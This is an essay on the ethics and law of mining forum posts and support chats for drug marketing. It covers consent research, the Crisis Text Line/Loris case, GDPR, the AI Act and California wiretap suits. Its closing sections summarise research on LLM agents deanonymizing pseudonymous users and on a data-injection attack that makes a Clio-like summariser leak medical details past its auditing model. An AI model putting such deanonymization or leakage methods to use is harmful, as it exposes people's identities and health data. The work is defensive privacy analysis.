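Golder and colleagues asked members of the public about using social media to find drug side effects, which is close to what the migraine project does. In 2018 they interviewed 24 people in York, held a focus group with three mothers and started discussions on three patient forums, where 20 people replied. Most of the 47 supported the idea, mainly because it could make drugs safer. Four rejected any research use of social media. Three of those four were from the patient forums, the group most like the migraine forum's members, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

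The participants disagreed about whether researchers need consent. Most said it depended on whether the writer stayed anonymous, how public the site was and how sensitive the subject was. They objected much less to counts than to direct quotations. Almost all rejected terms and conditions as a way of asking for consent. One forum member, who had been severely paranoid while using the forum, doubted they would have posted at all if they had known researchers might be reading. Some speakers might therefore prefer not to be told, though a firm should hesitate to use this as a reason for secrecy.

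When participants considered who was doing the research, profit worried them most. One man approved of trying to improve people's lives, but said, "if you're trying to generate profit, then no". A drug maker that studies side effects is trying to do both. Two health researchers conducted the interviews, so participants may have spoken more favorably about research than they would have to someone else.

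The Twitter survey had a larger sample, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Of the 268 respondents with public accounts, 65% said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But when asked what they would do if a university researcher requested one of their tweets, 53% said they would agree, 14% said they would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Many people evidently want researchers to ask even when they would say yes. A firm that skips the question because it predicts a yes still takes the decision away from them, and it overrides the people who would have refused.

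Respondents' comfort depended heavily on how researchers would use their tweets. About 21% were uncomfortable with having a tweet analyzed among millions of others, and 47% with having it analyzed among a few dozen. Some 37% were uncomfortable if people read it, but only 17% if only a computer program analyzed it. That last figure may not apply to today's AI, because few respondents in 2016 would have imagined a program that could work out their state of mind and suggest how to advertise to them. Nearly half were uncomfortable with researchers using their entire Twitter history, which is the kind of material needed for a detailed profile.

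Both studies asked mainly about research, and people probably trust marketers less. Eysenbach cites earlier work showing that people generally distrust data use by technology and drug companies more than data use for pure research. In a later survey about Facebook, people's judgments depended more on whether they knew about the research than on its subject or purpose.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

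Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit that lets people in crisis text with trained volunteers. From February 2016 it invited academics to apply to study its conversations, with identifying details removed, and its website promised that it would never share the data for commercial use. *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024), written by a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of the organization, reports that the promise was gone from the site by the end of July 2017. In January 2018 Crisis Text Line licensed its conversation data to Loris.ai, a new for-profit company in which it held a stake and whose head also ran the nonprofit.

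Loris sold software that helps customer service staff judge a customer's mood and word their replies. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the company said its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages. Politico reported the data-sharing arrangement between Loris and Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit mental health helpline, on January 28, 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later. The nonprofit said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020.

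Crisis Text Line told the BBC that all texters consented to its terms, which it sent as an automatic reply to their first message. Few people who are thinking about suicide will stop to read a privacy policy. The technology scholar danah boyd, who was on the board, recalls in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) knowing "darn straight that no one would read it". Texters also had little freedom to refuse, because they had to accept the sharing of anonymized data with Loris before they could talk to a counselor, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. They could withdraw by texting a codeword that deleted their data, but counselors explained this only to those who asked.

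boyd writes that the board turned down many groups that wanted to buy the data outright, and that it needed a source of income other than donations. Loris was supposed to teach companies' employees what counselors had learned about difficult conversations. boyd hoped that if more people had those skills, fewer would need a crisis line, but later concluded that the vote for Loris had been a mistake.

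The nonprofit also used conversations to train its own counselors without explicit consent, and boyd still thinks it would have been unethical not to. Contextual integrity explains how someone can accept that and object to Loris. People text a crisis line to get help, and better counselors help the next person who texts, while better replies to angry shoppers don't help people in crisis. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had supported the nonprofit's work on privacy techniques for academic research, but it said that commercial research on these messages crossed an ethical line however thoroughly they were anonymized. Removing names lowers the risk of exposure, but the people who sent the messages were still asking for help, not contributing to a software product.

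The arrangement would have been objectionable even if Crisis Text Line had never promised that there would be no commercial use. Eysenbach suggests that the main mistake was to make that promise and then change course. That was certainly a mistake, but the promise was on a page for researchers, and few texters can have seen it.

The volunteers' words were in the data too. Reierson writes that Crisis Text Line first published terms for volunteers in October 2022, and that these did not apply retroactively. Company support chats raise the same issue, since half of each conversation comes from an employee who can't easily refuse.

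### What could replace individual consent

Crisis Text Line had an ethics committee of outside experts to review research proposals, but apparently nobody consulted it about Loris. Any substitute for consent has this weakness if a company can exempt its commercial projects. Some substitutes still work better than others, and Improving Peer Online Forums, the study of seven UK mental health forums that Lobban describes, tried several.

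Some forums asked people at registration whether researchers could use their posts, and let them join either way. On one of these, the researchers got access to 53% of the data. Where forums had not asked, or had made agreement compulsory, the hosts emailed their members if the community was small enough. About 4.8% consented, though most people who ignore an email haven't refused. The two figures come from different forums and don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that when and how people are asked matters a great deal.

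These results also weaken the claim that asking for consent is impracticable. On the migraine forum, 4.8% of the members would be 288 people, twelve times as many as Golder and colleagues interviewed. They might not be typical, and Lobban points out that studying only those who consent breaks up the conversations. Researchers could still identify topics and measure sentiment, and the drug maker needs little more than that to learn why people quit. An optional question at registration would get consent from many more members. One forum in the study refused to add the question because its hosts feared that fewer people would join. The study's advisers expected instead that people would trust the forum more, but nobody has tested this.

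On public forums, the team posted a notice describing the study, which it had developed with the moderators, and offered to remove the posts of anyone who objected. One member wrote that the study's website was reassuring, and nobody asked for removal. It is hard to know what that silence meant, because the posts went back to March 2016 and many of the people who wrote them had probably left before the notice appeared. In the Twitter survey, 29% said they would opt out of all academic research if they could, which suggests that when nobody objects to a notice, it has missed some people who would have. A permanent account setting would be better than a separate notice for each project, because members could use it before any study began.

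Forum moderators sometimes refuse permission, so asking them is more than a formality. When Golder and colleagues asked seven patient forums for permission to start a discussion, only three agreed. Moderators know what would upset their members, and they can bargain with a company in a way that one member can't. But neither moderators nor a majority of members can consent for someone who objects, so members should be able to opt out even if the moderators approve.

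Paid panels avoid the problem by recruiting people who agree to take part. The drug maker could pay 300 people with migraine to describe why they stopped taking the drug. It would lose the frankness of people talking among themselves, and payment attracts impostors. Lobban's team offered £10 vouchers for a survey and received 1,554 complete responses. It excluded 440 completed in under five minutes, which it considered impossible for anyone paying attention. It then excluded more with suspicious email addresses, leaving 791.

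In data donation, people download their own posts or chats and give them, in the original words, to a project they have read about. This can meet all the conditions of consent if donors can later withdraw their data. However, donors are not typical people, and their files may contain other members' replies.

Patient advisers tell researchers what patients would find acceptable, but they don't consent on anyone's behalf. The value of their advice depends on who they are and whether anyone has to act on it. Lobban's advisory group had 22 members: 13 moderators, five public advisers and only four forum users.

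Drug companies have begun to study what patients say on social media. In *Patient Listening on Social Media for Patient-Focused Drug Development*, Cimiano, Collins and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies or an analytics firm, describe social listening as passive because it neither requires nor allows direct interaction with patients. Their review of 63 articles lists 16 drug companies that had sponsored such studies, and its sources include closed networks as well as public sites. The paper is meant to combine the views of patients, industry and regulators, but the patients' views come from publicly available information.

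The Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes collaboration in drug research and took part in that paper, has since decided to ask patients directly whether its methods match their expectations and concerns. According to Pharmaceutical Market Europe's *Pistoia Alliance publishes first best-practice framework for ethical social media use* (2026), it planned to begin in March 2026 with 54 patients from the United States, Spain and Germany who have cancer, heart disease or a rare disease. A survey of 300 to 400 patients was to follow, and the alliance was seeking support for it from regulators and drug companies. By the time of the announcement, experts from four drug companies and an analytics firm had already published their framework for good practice, so the alliance is consulting patients late in the process. The alliance has also developed a questionnaire to help companies decide whether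 to use social listening at all. The patients will have had real influence if their answers lead a company to drop a study it could have run.

For the migraine project, I think the firm should get the moderators' approval, post a notice that names the drug maker and its question, wait a few weeks, and leave out anyone who objects. If the drug maker later wants to use the posts for advertising, the firm should ask again. It doesn't need to do any of this for blender reviews. A company that wants to use support chats for anything beyond support should ask at the end of the chat, once the customer has the refund, so that nobody agrees just to get their money back.

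## What does the law require?

European Union law already largely requires whoever runs the study to tell the forum's members about it and let them object. People who post on an open forum in the United States have few such rights. The strictest relevant US rules restrict who may listen in when people call or message a company.

### When EU law lets a firm skip consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It applies to firms outside the EU if they monitor the behavior of people inside it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed bank had sent to an EU agency. The agency had replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that an opinion is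 information about the person who expresses it. Coded comments might not be personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the commenters, but the agency's duty to tell commenters where their comments would go did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them. The migraine posts are a simpler case because anyone can search for a sentence from an open forum and find the account that posted it.

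Most duties fall on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The drug maker chose the research question, so it is probably a controller even if it never sees a post. In 2018, under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court held that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility for visitors' data even though it received only anonymous statistics. The analytics firm is a *processor* as long as it follows the drug maker's instructions. If it reuses the posts to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use.

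A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is one of six, and companies that don't ask for it usually rely on *legitimate interests*, which has a three-step test. The first step requires the company to have a lawful interest. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court accepted that a commercial interest can qualify. The drug maker meets this requirement whether it wants to reduce the nausea or just sell more of the drug.

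The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The Court pointed out that the tennis association could have asked its members beforehand. The drug maker could likewise survey volunteers, although it might argue that people are less frank in surveys. That argument doesn't justify keeping usernames or details about members' husbands, which the company doesn't need to find out why people quit.

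Finally, the drug maker has to weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Forum members probably don't expect the drug maker to analyze their threads, which counts against it. Deleting usernames and reporting only totals counts in its favor. A study of side effects could well pass, but a study of which fears keep people on the drug probably wouldn't. The drug maker does this weighing itself, and usually nobody checks the result unless someone complains.

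### Health data that people have made public

Legitimate interests alone can't justify the migraine study. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health unless one of a list of exceptions applies, and the Court reads "health" broadly. In 2024 it held that an online order for a medicine counts, even if the medicine needs no prescription. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that when a company collects sensitive and harmless data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The prohibition applies even if the sensitive information is wrong, so if the firm's model mistakenly infers that a member is depressed, the firm is still handling health data. The US rules for research leave that case unclear.

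One exception is explicit consent. Another, which the analytics firm would want to rely on, covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court said that people who post on a site do this only if they have clearly chosen to open their data to an unlimited number of people, for example through settings they understood. A member who describes nausea on a forum that plainly tells users anyone can read it has arguably made that choice. A member who posts in a section that requires a login has not, and someone who believed that only patients could see the thread probably hasn't either.

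The exception also covers only what people reveal about themselves. If a wife writes about her husband's drinking problem, he has not made it manifestly public. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to target advertising at him. By the same reasoning, a member who writes openly about migraine has not made public the depression that a model infers from the timing and tone of her posts.

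Even where the exception applies, it only lifts the special prohibition on health data. The firm still has to pass the three-step test, so whether a post is public matters much less in EU law than it does before a US review board. A separate exception for scientific research depends on further EU or national legislation, and a confidential marketing study is unlikely to qualify for it.

### The duty to tell people

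Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must tell that person, normally within a month. The company must state who the controller is, why it wants the data, its legal basis, where it got the data and who will receive it. It must also tell the person about their right to object. They can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons to do with their own situation. If the company uses their data for direct marketing to them, they can object without giving a reason, and the company must stop.

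The firm would answer that it has 6,000 pseudonyms and no addresses. The law excuses it from notifying people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in research and statistics. It must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. A page on the firm's website might satisfy the wording, though hardly any forum members would find it. A notice at the top of the forum would reach the people who still use it, and the platform could also message every account.

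Regulators have sometimes enforced this duty to inform people when the data was public. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode, a company that had collected details of millions of business owners from public registers but informed only those whose email addresses it had. A court later annulled the fine but upheld much of the order to inform people. Of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode did email, more than 12,000 objected to its use of their details, even though these were far less sensitive than posts on a migraine forum.

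### The reform under negotiation

The EU is revising these rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its changes to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, took effect in July 2026 and mostly concern deadlines. Its changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their position. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and any part of the text could change before Parliament and the Council agree.

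The member states want the GDPR to say explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. Many developers already do this, but lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, objected in *AI* (2026) that the change would create "massive loopholes" and called it digital expropriation. In the migraine project, the change would strengthen the drug maker's claim to a legal basis, but the separate prohibition on using health data would still apply.

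The member states also decided to keep the current definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymization, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Commission had proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify anyone from it. That change would have given analytics firms a reason to argue that a list of forum members' usernames and symptoms falls outside the law.

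### Emotions at work and in school

The AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban has applied since February 2025. The exceptions are narrow. In guidelines published that month, the Commission wrote that they do not cover general monitoring of employees' stress or burnout.

The ban is also narrower than its wording suggests. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Commission reads the ban the same way. The ban doesn't apply to a model that infers from a post about migraines that the writer is frightened, both because the model uses only text and because the writer is not at work or in school.

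During a support call, a bank may not use software that judges from an employee's voice whether the employee is getting angry. According to the Commission's guidelines, it may use the same software on the customer, even on the same call. The ban also doesn't stop the bank from running a model over the employee's written chats to look for signs of frustration. Lawmakers had reasons to protect employees first, since an employer has power over them and they can't easily refuse. But a customer who calls about an overdue loan is in a weak position too. The GDPR protects her, and the AI Act requires companies to tell people when a system reads their emotions from biometric data. The Act also classes such systems as high-risk, which brings further obligations, but the EU has postponed their start date.

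### A second listener on the call

In the United States, the most active dispute over AI and customers' speech concerns a wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). The law dates from 1967 and prohibits recording or intercepting private communications without the consent of everyone involved, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains. Section 631 forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a message in transit without that consent. People can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving any damage, the National Law Review notes, so a vendor that handles millions of calls could face very large claims.

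The law exempts the parties to a conversation. In 1975, a California court found no violation when a man recorded his own phone call and played it to others, because a person can't secretly overhear a call they are part of. In 1985, the state's supreme court ruled that someone who listened in on a woman's call with her ex-husband could be liable, even though she had asked them to listen. The law distinguishes between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live.

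When a company lets an AI vendor process its calls, judges have to decide whether the vendor is more like a tool the company uses, such as a tape recorder, or a third party eavesdropping on the call. The federal court in northern California has ruled both ways. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) involved software that let a diet company replay what visitors did on its website. The judge treated the software's maker as an extension of the diet company because it only captured and stored data for its client, and the complaint did not allege that it used the data itself.

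In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor was able to use the data for its own benefit, even if it never did. The judge reasoned that a separate clause of the statute already punishes using intercepted information, and that this clause would be redundant if a vendor counted as a listener only when it used what it heard.

*Ambriz v. Google* applied this capability test to Google's AI contact center software, which can answer a company's phone calls, transcribe them live and suggest replies to human staff. The Northern District of California dismissed the case in 2024 because Google was helping Verizon, and CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, which also covered calls to a home improvement chain, and the court let it proceed in February 2025. Google argued that it could train its models on the calls only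 with its business customers' permission, and that it had not trained on them. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the judge found it enough that Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its AI.

Six months later, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California likewise concluded that the software company ConverseNow could be a third party to a customer's call to Domino's. Eliza Taylor had called to order pizza and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice. According to her complaint, she believed that Domino's was the only other party on the call, but the voice belonged to ConverseNow. The company wrote on its website that processing millions of conversations a month made its system evolve faster, and its privacy policy allowed it to use the information to improve its advertisements and products.

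### Whose interests the vendor can serve

Under both tests, judges treat a vendor as part of the company that hired it if the vendor works only for that company. Judges who follow *Javier* treat a vendor as someone listening in if it could also work for itself. Whether the software helps or harms the caller doesn't matter under either test.

This leads to some odd results. A vendor risks a lawsuit if it reuses calls to make its software better at understanding people with strong accents, which helps future callers. It has a good defense if it locks away every recording and uses the calls only to tell the company which customers would put up with a price rise, even though the caller would much prefer the first use. The 1985 case also fits poorly with the idea that loyalty to one party excuses listening in, because the person on the extension was listening at that party's request.

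The test still gives vendors a useful incentive to make reusing calls technically impossible, because that is safer for them than merely promising not to do it. The caller's words are then used for fewer purposes. EU law similarly treats a processor that reuses data as a controller, but the caller also keeps her rights against the original company.

### Where the dispute stands

Courts remain divided. In a case Holland & Knight (2026) summarized in May, a judge acknowledged the split and adopted the capability test against Invoca, which analyzes phone calls for other companies. The judge held that undisclosed phrase-spotting, AI conversation analysis and sentiment detection by a third party could amount to eavesdropping. Of these decisions, this one involves the analysis most like what a marketing department would buy.

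The decisions against Google, ConverseNow and Invoca only allowed the complaints to go ahead, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Proving them is harder. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a customer had used the chat feature on a shoe company's website. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the company because the evidence showed at most that its vendor *could* read the messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). A vendor may therefore count as a third party because of what it could do with the data, but still win because nobody can show that it listened live. This also means that a firm that receives a batch of transcripts the next morning is safer under section 631 than one that analyzes the call as it happens, even though the customer has given away the same information.

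Plaintiffs who sue in federal court must also show that they were harmed. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a complaint alleging that Google had turned on its Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed. They have since amended the complaint, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). A newer suit concerns SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller was told that the call would be recorded, but she argues that she was not told another company would use the recording to improve its AI. If courts agree, the usual recorded warning will no longer be enough for many vendors.

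The first version of SB 690, a 2025 California bill, would have ended most of these cases by stopping private lawsuits over wiretapping done for a "commercial business purpose" (Fenwick). The governor signed a much narrower version on September 30, 2026. It ends private suits over website tools that log routing data, such as IP addresses, but does not affect claims about listening to calls and chats (Nixon Peabody, 2026).

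### Broken promises about health data

Laws that protect private calls don't help a member of an open forum, because anyone can read the posts. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, and a patient forum is usually none of these. California's general privacy law excludes information that people have made available to the public. This leaves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

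The FTC has used this power against companies that shared health data for advertising. In 2023 it accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, of telling Facebook and Google about users' medications and illnesses after promising not to. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising. The same year, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle similar charges. It had used the email addresses of people looking for therapy to target ads at them and at people like them.

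Customers have brought their own cases. A federal judge in California said he would approve a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared health data with Google, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

The FTC's cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp relied heavily on the companies' promises. If the migraine forum told members it would never sell their posts and then licensed them to the analytics firm, the FTC would have a strong case. If the forum's terms had allowed the sale, the case would be much weaker, even though few members had read them. The FTC also has little authority over nonprofits, so it might have had trouble holding Crisis Text Line to its promise about commercial use.

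### What a firm may still do

In the United States, the analytics firm can probably copy the open forum, build a profile of each pseudonymous member and use a model to estimate who is depressed, without telling anyone. Doing so might breach the forum's terms, but the platform would have the claim, not the members. A company can also study its own support chats fairly freely. According to the National Law Review, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025, in a case involving Papa John's, that a party to a conversation can't be liable under section 631 for eavesdropping on it. So a bank that uses its own software can look for customers who are too anxious to argue about a fee, as long as it has consent for any recording.

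European law prevents more of this, but it mostly regulates personal data, and an aggregate report may contain none. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, yet a report that files half the complaints about the drug's effects under "cost" isn't inaccurate about any identifiable person. The AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm. That ban probably wouldn't cover an advertising agency that reads in a report that patients fear another attack and then writes the campaign itself.

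If the migraine drug needs a prescription, EU law forbids advertising it to the public, so the drug maker would have to run the campaign outside the EU. The United States allows such advertisements if they are truthful and mention the risks. The drug maker could post a proper notice on the forum, leave out everyone who objects, study the other European members' fears, and use what it learns to keep American patients on a drug they would be better off without. Those patients may never have posted on the forum, in which case data protection law gives them no right to object.

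## Can an AI identify a speaker, and do aggregate reports prevent it?

European law protects forum posts if someone could reasonably work out who wrote them, and US research rules apply a similar test. The migraine forum's members use pseudonyms, but these protect people much less than they did a few years ago. The drug maker will receive only an aggregate report, which can protect members better, though only against some harms and only if the analytics firm prepares for people who will try to get around that protection.

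### How harmless details add up

People who post under a pseudonym hide their names but usually describe their lives. Suppose a member of the migraine forum lives in a city of 600,000 adults. In one thread she mentions that she teaches chemistry, which might be true of one adult in a thousand there, or 600 people. In another she complains about a sleepless night with her twins. If one in sixty of those teachers has twins, ten people are left. A year later she writes that a migraine nearly kept her from running a marathon. If one in twenty chemistry teachers with twins ran one, she is probably the only person who fits. None of these facts was secret, and she may not remember posting all three.

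Researchers have known for decades that people can be identified from supposedly anonymous data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an early finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Other researchers later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using a few films per person. That method needed structured data, such as a list of films and scores. To do the same with forum posts, an investigator had to read them, and few people would spend hours identifying an ordinary forum member.

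### Matching accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can now identify people from their online posts. To avoid unmasking strangers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description based on each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest.

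*Recall* is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies, here 226 of 338, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. An attacker who guesses only when very confident raises precision but finds fewer people. Low precision is also dangerous, because every wrong guess attributes someone's posts about an illness to a person who never wrote them.

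The researchers also built a separate system that compares large sets of profiles, and tested it against an adapted version of the Netflix method.

| What the researchers matched | People to find | Precision | Recall | Recall of the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 99% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones | 5,000 | 99% | About a third | Close to 0% |
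| Reddit users across movie communities | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% | 0% |

Recall was low in the movie communities because the system had only people's opinions of films to work from, and the average user had mentioned two or three of the same titles in both profiles. Recall rose steeply with the amount people had written. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more. A migraine forum member who has posted for years about work, family and doctors has revealed far more about themselves than these users did by discussing films.

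The Hacker News figures probably overstate the risk to most people, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and has probably written freely about jobs and projects. The Reddit tests were easier in a different way, because the researchers split one person's activity in two and matched the halves. Someone who keeps a separate account for a health forum may write differently there.

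Each person in these tests also had a match to find, but some forum members have no public profile, and any guess about them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find about 9% of the people who did, at 90% precision. I would not rely on that estimate, because it holds only if the system guesses a match for no more than roughly one in a million people who have none, and the researchers tested it on just 5,000 such people.

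The most realistic test used interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent worked on 33 interviews and appears to have named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to check these matches by hand, so the true numbers are uncertain.

Unlike the agent, a drug maker may already have a list of customers, such as the people enrolled in its discount program, and a short list makes matching easier. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles at 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% with 89,000. They warn that companies could connect forum posts to customer profiles for "hyper-targeted advertising". Even without a customer list, running the agent on all 6,000 members would cost between $6,000 and $24,000, which a drug maker could easily afford. The study used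 models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones can probably do better.

### Traits without a name

A company can also use what a model infers about people without learning who they are. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Earlier work showed that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income. A platform that runs the analysis itself can show an advertisement to the account it has profiled without knowing the user's name.

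Support chats offer less anonymity because the company usually knows who the customer is. If a bank's model infers that a customer is anxious and short of money, that inference goes straight into a file under the customer's name.

These profiles are also less reliable than the accuracy figures suggest. If a model is right about each of five traits 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all five right for only 59% of people.

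The researchers who studied scams removed names from the text before using outside models, but removing names does not prevent such inferences, because the clues are in what people describe. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that text often still reveals sensitive traits after commercial tools have removed the obvious identifiers.

### How Clio produces an aggregate report

The firm can keep the posts to itself and give the client only a description of groups. Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude, is the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its steps in *Clio*, and an analytics firm could apply them to the migraine forum.

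First, a model reads each conversation and extracts the answer to a set question, such as what the user wanted help with. It has instructions to leave out private information. On the forum, the question might be why a member stopped taking the drug, and one answer might be "nausea in the first weeks".

Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. "Nausea in the first weeks" and "felt sick after every dose" would probably end up in the same cluster.

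Clio next drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then reads a sample of each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private details. Finally, a model audits the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description reveals private information. Clio also groups the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "side effects" and move down to "nausea".

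Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, processing the migraine forum's 40,000 posts would cost less than $20, so cost is no reason to skip these protections.

Under their demanding privacy standard, a description fails if it identifies a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees, even if it names nobody. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They acknowledge that no single layer of protection is perfect and that formal guarantees are hard to apply to a system that writes free text.

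The minimum cluster size can fail to protect people without the other layers. Suppose 60 members of the migraine forum work at the same hospital and all describe hiding their attacks from its management. The group may be large enough to pass the minimum, but a description that mentions the hospital would expose them all because they share the same secret. A colleague who knows that one of them uses the forum could infer, without finding her post, that she hides her attacks.

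### What happens when a summary quotes people

Clio's model is instructed to describe conversations in general terms. Many commercial reports instead quote a few typical comments, because clients like to see what people wrote. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much these quotes can reveal.

Mehta, who works at Adobe, generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and distinctive phrases in about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into clusters and wrote a summary of each that quoted examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted text, 50 had at least one piece of it in the summary. When Mehta published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used a filter to delete identifiers, nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

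Both results depend heavily on how Mehta set up the test. If most conversations contain an email address or something like it, a summary that quotes a few of them will almost certainly include one, and Mehta notes that such leaks are to be expected. The share of planted items that leaked, 51 of 1,835 or about 3%, is a better guide to the risk that any one writer faced. The filter was given the patterns of the planted text, and it would not detect a description like "the chemistry teacher with twins who ran the marathon". Mehta did not test the minimum size and the filter separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

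The minimum of 25 also applies to conversations, not people. On a forum where a few members write much of the text, 25 posts could come from three of them. Clio avoids this by also setting a minimum number of accounts.

The migraine report should therefore leave out quotations as well as links to the original posts.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

Mehta looked for accidental leaks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an attacker could deliberately make a system like Clio leak. They attacked a local copy, not Anthropic's own system, and tried to learn the disease mentioned in each of 100 invented medical conversations mixed with about 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection. In their scenario, the attacker saw only the finished summaries but could add conversations to the data beforehand. The attacker also knew how the system worked, which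 diseases were possible, and the target's age, gender and one symptom.

The attacker's success depended on which models ran the system. With Alibaba's open Qwen models, the attacker recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. With Anthropic's Claude models, the figure was 17%. The researchers reached 22% by guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone, but someone who guesses doesn't know which guesses are right, whereas every answer the attacker gave with Claude was correct.

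Larger datasets made the attack harder. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker succeeded in only 2% of cases, even when they knew five of the target's symptoms. That is still a serious failure for the people affected, since their medical information is exposed with near certainty.

Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 summaries from which the attacker had learned the disease, and Clio's final audit flagged none of them. The auditing model gave more than half of them the best possible score, partly because they contained no names or addresses and it treated age and gender as common information, even though those details were enough to point to one person.

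The experiment used artificial conversations, and its Claude version used models that were already old when the paper appeared. One of the three authors also works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, and helped develop a rival system that the paper recommends over Clio's approach. These limitations don't account for the failed audit, but they are a reason not to treat 65% as an estimate of the risk to Claude's users.

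### Anthropic's pilot and its audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say the company commented on whether such an attack was feasible and acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring restrictions on who could use Clio and better ways to detect and remove sensitive details.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that gave outsiders a way to use the system, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analysis itself and gave the researchers only descriptions of clusters and the percentage of conversations in each. Its staff read every description before sharing it, and the company then published the results.

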